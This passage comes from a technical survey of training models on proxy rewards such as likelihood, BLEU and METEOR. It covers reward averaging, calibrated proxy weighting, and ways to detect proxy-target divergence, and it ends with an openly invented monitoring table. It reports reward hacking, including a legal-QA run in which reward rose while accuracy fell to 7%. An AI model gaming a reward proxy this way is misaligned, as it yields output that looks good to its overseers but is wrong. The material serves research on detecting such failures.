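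One visual question answering experiment started with a model trained on likelihood, then tuned one copy on BLEU1 and another on METEOR. BLEU1 measures the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and METEOR also credits synonyms. Both give partial credit where VQA accuracy gives none. For example, "He is looking down" scores 0.25 on BLEU1 if the reference is "down". Averaging the two copies produced a range of compromises between the two scores.

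The experiment measured success by the same two metrics, so it doesn't show that mixing improves VQA accuracy. If the target is itself a weighted sum of the rewards, and the averaged models include the best possible compromises, then one of those models is best for the target. But mixing can't correct a mistake that both rewards share, such as giving high credit to an answer that differs from the reference only by the word "not".

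In captioning, mixtures of two copies often scored higher than either copy on metrics that neither had trained on. But when Rame and colleagues added a safety detector to two measures of image beauty, averaging did worse than training on a combined reward. The detector tended to give higher scores to low-quality images, so its reward conflicted with the others.

A developer can also combine accuracy with a graded score. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that simply blending the two often destabilises training. Its method uses a checker to separate right responses from wrong ones, then limits the range of the graded score within each set. With likelihood as the graded score, right answers might score between 0.9 and 1.1 and wrong ones between −0.1 and 0.1, so no wrong answer could outscore a right one. If every attempt at a question is wrong, however, GRPO would scale the small differences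 up to their usual size, and likelihood alone would determine the update.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses a different compromise between accuracy training and maximum likelihood, keeping only the first $T$ terms of its series for $\log p$. A question with success rate $p$ then gets a weight of $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$. With $T = 8$ and a success rate of 1%, the weight is 7.7, compared with 1 under accuracy training and 100 under maximum likelihood.

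### Weighting a proxy by its reliability

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, correct for an unreliable proxy when the model answers, without retraining it. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. With one model and one proxy, it chooses answers with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, e^{w\,r(x,y)}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for answer $y$, $r$ is the proxy score, and $\alpha$ and $w$ are the weights on each. Raising $\alpha$ concentrates probability on the model's favourite answer, and setting $w$ to zero ignores the proxy. The method adjusts both weights to maximise accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers.

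The test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with 200 questions for setting the weights and 4,041 for evaluation. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 63.4% when it sampled answers and 66.1% with greedy decoding. The proxy was artificial, so the researchers could set how often it favoured the right answer. Following the proxy alone gave an accuracy equal to that rate, so a proxy that was right 50% of the time did worse than the unaided model. The calibrated combination generally did better than either the model or the proxy alone. The fair baseline for the combination is 66.1%, because a large $\alpha$ produces greedy decoding without any help from the proxy.

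A proxy that is right less often than chance can still help, because its choice of an option is evidence against that option. Suppose a question has four options and the proxy picks the right one 10% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly. Each option it doesn't pick then has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives the options probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and the proxy picks the first, the best correction divides the first probability by three, which corresponds to a $w$ of −1.1. After rescaling, the first option has 0.18 and the second has 0.48, so the model's answer changes from the first to the second. If the proxy were right exactly 25% of the time, its choice would carry no information, and $w$ should be zero.

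ScienceQA questions have between two and five options, and random guessing scores about 40%. The calibrated weight became negative below roughly that score. When the researchers allowed only positive weights, accuracy fell back to the unaided model's level instead.

The synthetic proxy makes the problem easier than it would be in training because its error rate stays fixed. A policy trained on a proxy moves towards outputs the proxy overrates, so weights set at the start may soon be wrong. A sample of 200 also has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is too large to distinguish a proxy that is right 38% of the time from guessing.

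A second test used likelihood itself as the proxy. Four language models scored sampled solutions to school mathematics problems by average log-likelihood. When the small model Gemma-3-1B wrote the solutions, its accuracy was 43.7%, the best simple selection by likelihood reached 59.4%, and selecting the highest calibrated score reached 62.8%. When the strongest of the four wrote them, calibration had no advantage, reaching 84.3% against 84.5% for simple selection.

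Adding more proxies helps less if they make the same mistakes. In Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino's simplified model of yes-or-no questions, four scores that are each right 69% of the time can reach 84% accuracy when combined if their errors are independent, but only 74% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### Tracking the proxy against the target

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested two warning measures on a training run designed to fail. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The smoothed reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

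Their first measure is the correlation between proxy and target scores over a moving window of recent responses. The second, the regret gap, measures how much of the proxy's gain the target has failed to match:

$$G_t = (P_t - P_0) - k\,(T_t - T_0)$$

Here $P$ and $T$ are the smoothed proxy and target scores, and $k$ converts target points into proxy points. $k$ is set using data from the first tenth of training, which assumes that the two scores move together during that period.

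The correlation stayed near zero, ending at −0.02, and the regret gap ended at 1.10. Both correctly showed that a higher reward wasn't bringing more right answers, but neither revealed the collapse in accuracy. The target score gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model was right on 50% of questions and wrong on 40%, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it answered only 11% and averaged about 0.03, so the score barely distinguished a model that had mostly stopped answering from one that was guessing.

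The regret gap also depends on the target not getting worse during the first tenth of training. In this run, accuracy on a smaller test set had already fallen from 50% to 33% by step 45 of 476. If the proxy rises while the target falls in that period, $k$ becomes negative, and later losses on the target then reduce the gap instead of increasing it. KL divergence would have been little use as a warning either, since it was only 0.007 at step 45.

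The correlation between proxy score and accuracy, computed over a moving window, can miss a decline in accuracy even when accuracy is measured well. Suppose responses with proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 early in training, and later responses with scores of 3, 4 and 5 have accuracies of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The correlation is perfect in both windows, but average accuracy has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4.

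Two simpler measures, answer format and response length, showed where the problem was. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, and average length rose from 136 tokens to about 250, close to the 256-token limit. The instructions told the model to put its answer last, so the limit may have cut the answer off. Sahoo and Shenk say that testing with a higher limit would show whether the model had also learned to avoid answering.

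One diagnostic was designed to detect responses that looked lawyerly without being correct. It relied mainly on length, which the reward also favoured, so its score rose to 0.98 out of 1 and no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones. Using likelihood to monitor a model trained on likelihood has the same weakness.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that tracking length or formatting catches only known problems. They describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to a model's outputs during training. Swapping the image in a visual question is a similar test applied to the input. Yao and colleagues' newly rewarded failure rate tracks bad responses that have gained reward, but it requires a reliable judge.

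### Measuring the target on held-out questions

Reward can rise whether the target is improving or collapsing, so the reward curve alone can't distinguish the two. Reward rose in both Pinto and colleagues' detection experiment and Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, but the metric improved in the first while accuracy fell in the second. Detecting the gap requires a measure of the target that training doesn't optimise, taken on questions the model hasn't trained on.

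Wang reports a case where accuracy fell as the reference answers became more likely, though the model was trained with supervised learning rather than a likelihood reward. On SLAKE, a set of medical image questions with short written answers, training raised the typical probability of a reference-answer token from 1.3% to 69%, and likelihood also improved on held-out questions. But exact-match accuracy on the training questions fell from 56.6% to 2.3%.

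The model had mostly learned the answers but no longer stopped after giving them. The first item in its output matched the reference 72% of the time, but it then continued with a list. The typical probability of the token that ends an answer fell from 99% to 0.14%, probably partly because the training examples had left that token out. The likelihood score also left it out. With the token included, the log-likelihood of a one-token answer would have fallen from about −4.4 to −6.9, a clear warning.

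The developer also has to measure likelihood on the tokens the model generates. In Wang's multiple-choice experiment, a standard scoring method treated the answer letter as a separate token, but the model usually generated the letter and the preceding bracket as one token. The highest-scoring letter differed from the model's written answer on 60% of 1,500 questions.

Detecting small changes requires large test sets. With 2,000 questions, Wang's 1.1-point gain from likelihood training had a 95% confidence interval from −0.85 to 3.05, which includes zero. A developer who repeatedly chooses checkpoints using the same questions also starts to fit those choices to them, so the final test needs separate questions.

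### A worked monitoring table

The table below uses invented numbers as an illustration. A model reasons briefly before giving a short answer, and is rewarded for the likelihood of the reference answer, excluding the end token. The developer tests it on 2,000 held-out questions. All six later checkpoints have the same likelihood, so the developer can't tell them apart from the reward curve.

| Checkpoint | Mean log-likelihood | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy, image removed | Output length in tokens | What the pattern would indicate |
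|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.60 | 60% | 48% | 35% | 40 | Baseline |
| 1 | −1.20 | 66% | 55% | 35% | 42 | Real improvement that depends on the image |
| 2 | −1.20 | 60% | 42% | 35% | 41 | Probability spread over more answers; greedy decoding avoids the loss |
| 3 | −1.20 | 54% | 50% | 35% | 40 | Wrong answers overtaking right ones; return to an earlier checkpoint or change the reward |
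| 4 | −1.20 | 65% | 54% | 46% | 40 | Better guessing from the question; test with wrong images |
| 5 | −1.20 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 256 | Failure to stop; read the outputs and check the end token |
| 6 | −1.20 | 55% | 46% | 34% | 6 | Loss of useful reasoning; compare with a run that preserves it |

These patterns suggest possible causes but don't prove them. For example, the model at checkpoint 5 may be able to answer most of the questions correctly, and scoring only the first item of each output would show whether it can.

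Testing without the image can also fail to detect a growing reliance on the question. In Wang's multiple-choice experiment, likelihood training barely changed accuracy without an image, from 36.5% to 36.2%, but raised accuracy with the wrong image from 31.3% to 34.6%. The image therefore appeared to matter more after training when it was removed, but less when it was replaced with the wrong one, so a developer should run both tests.
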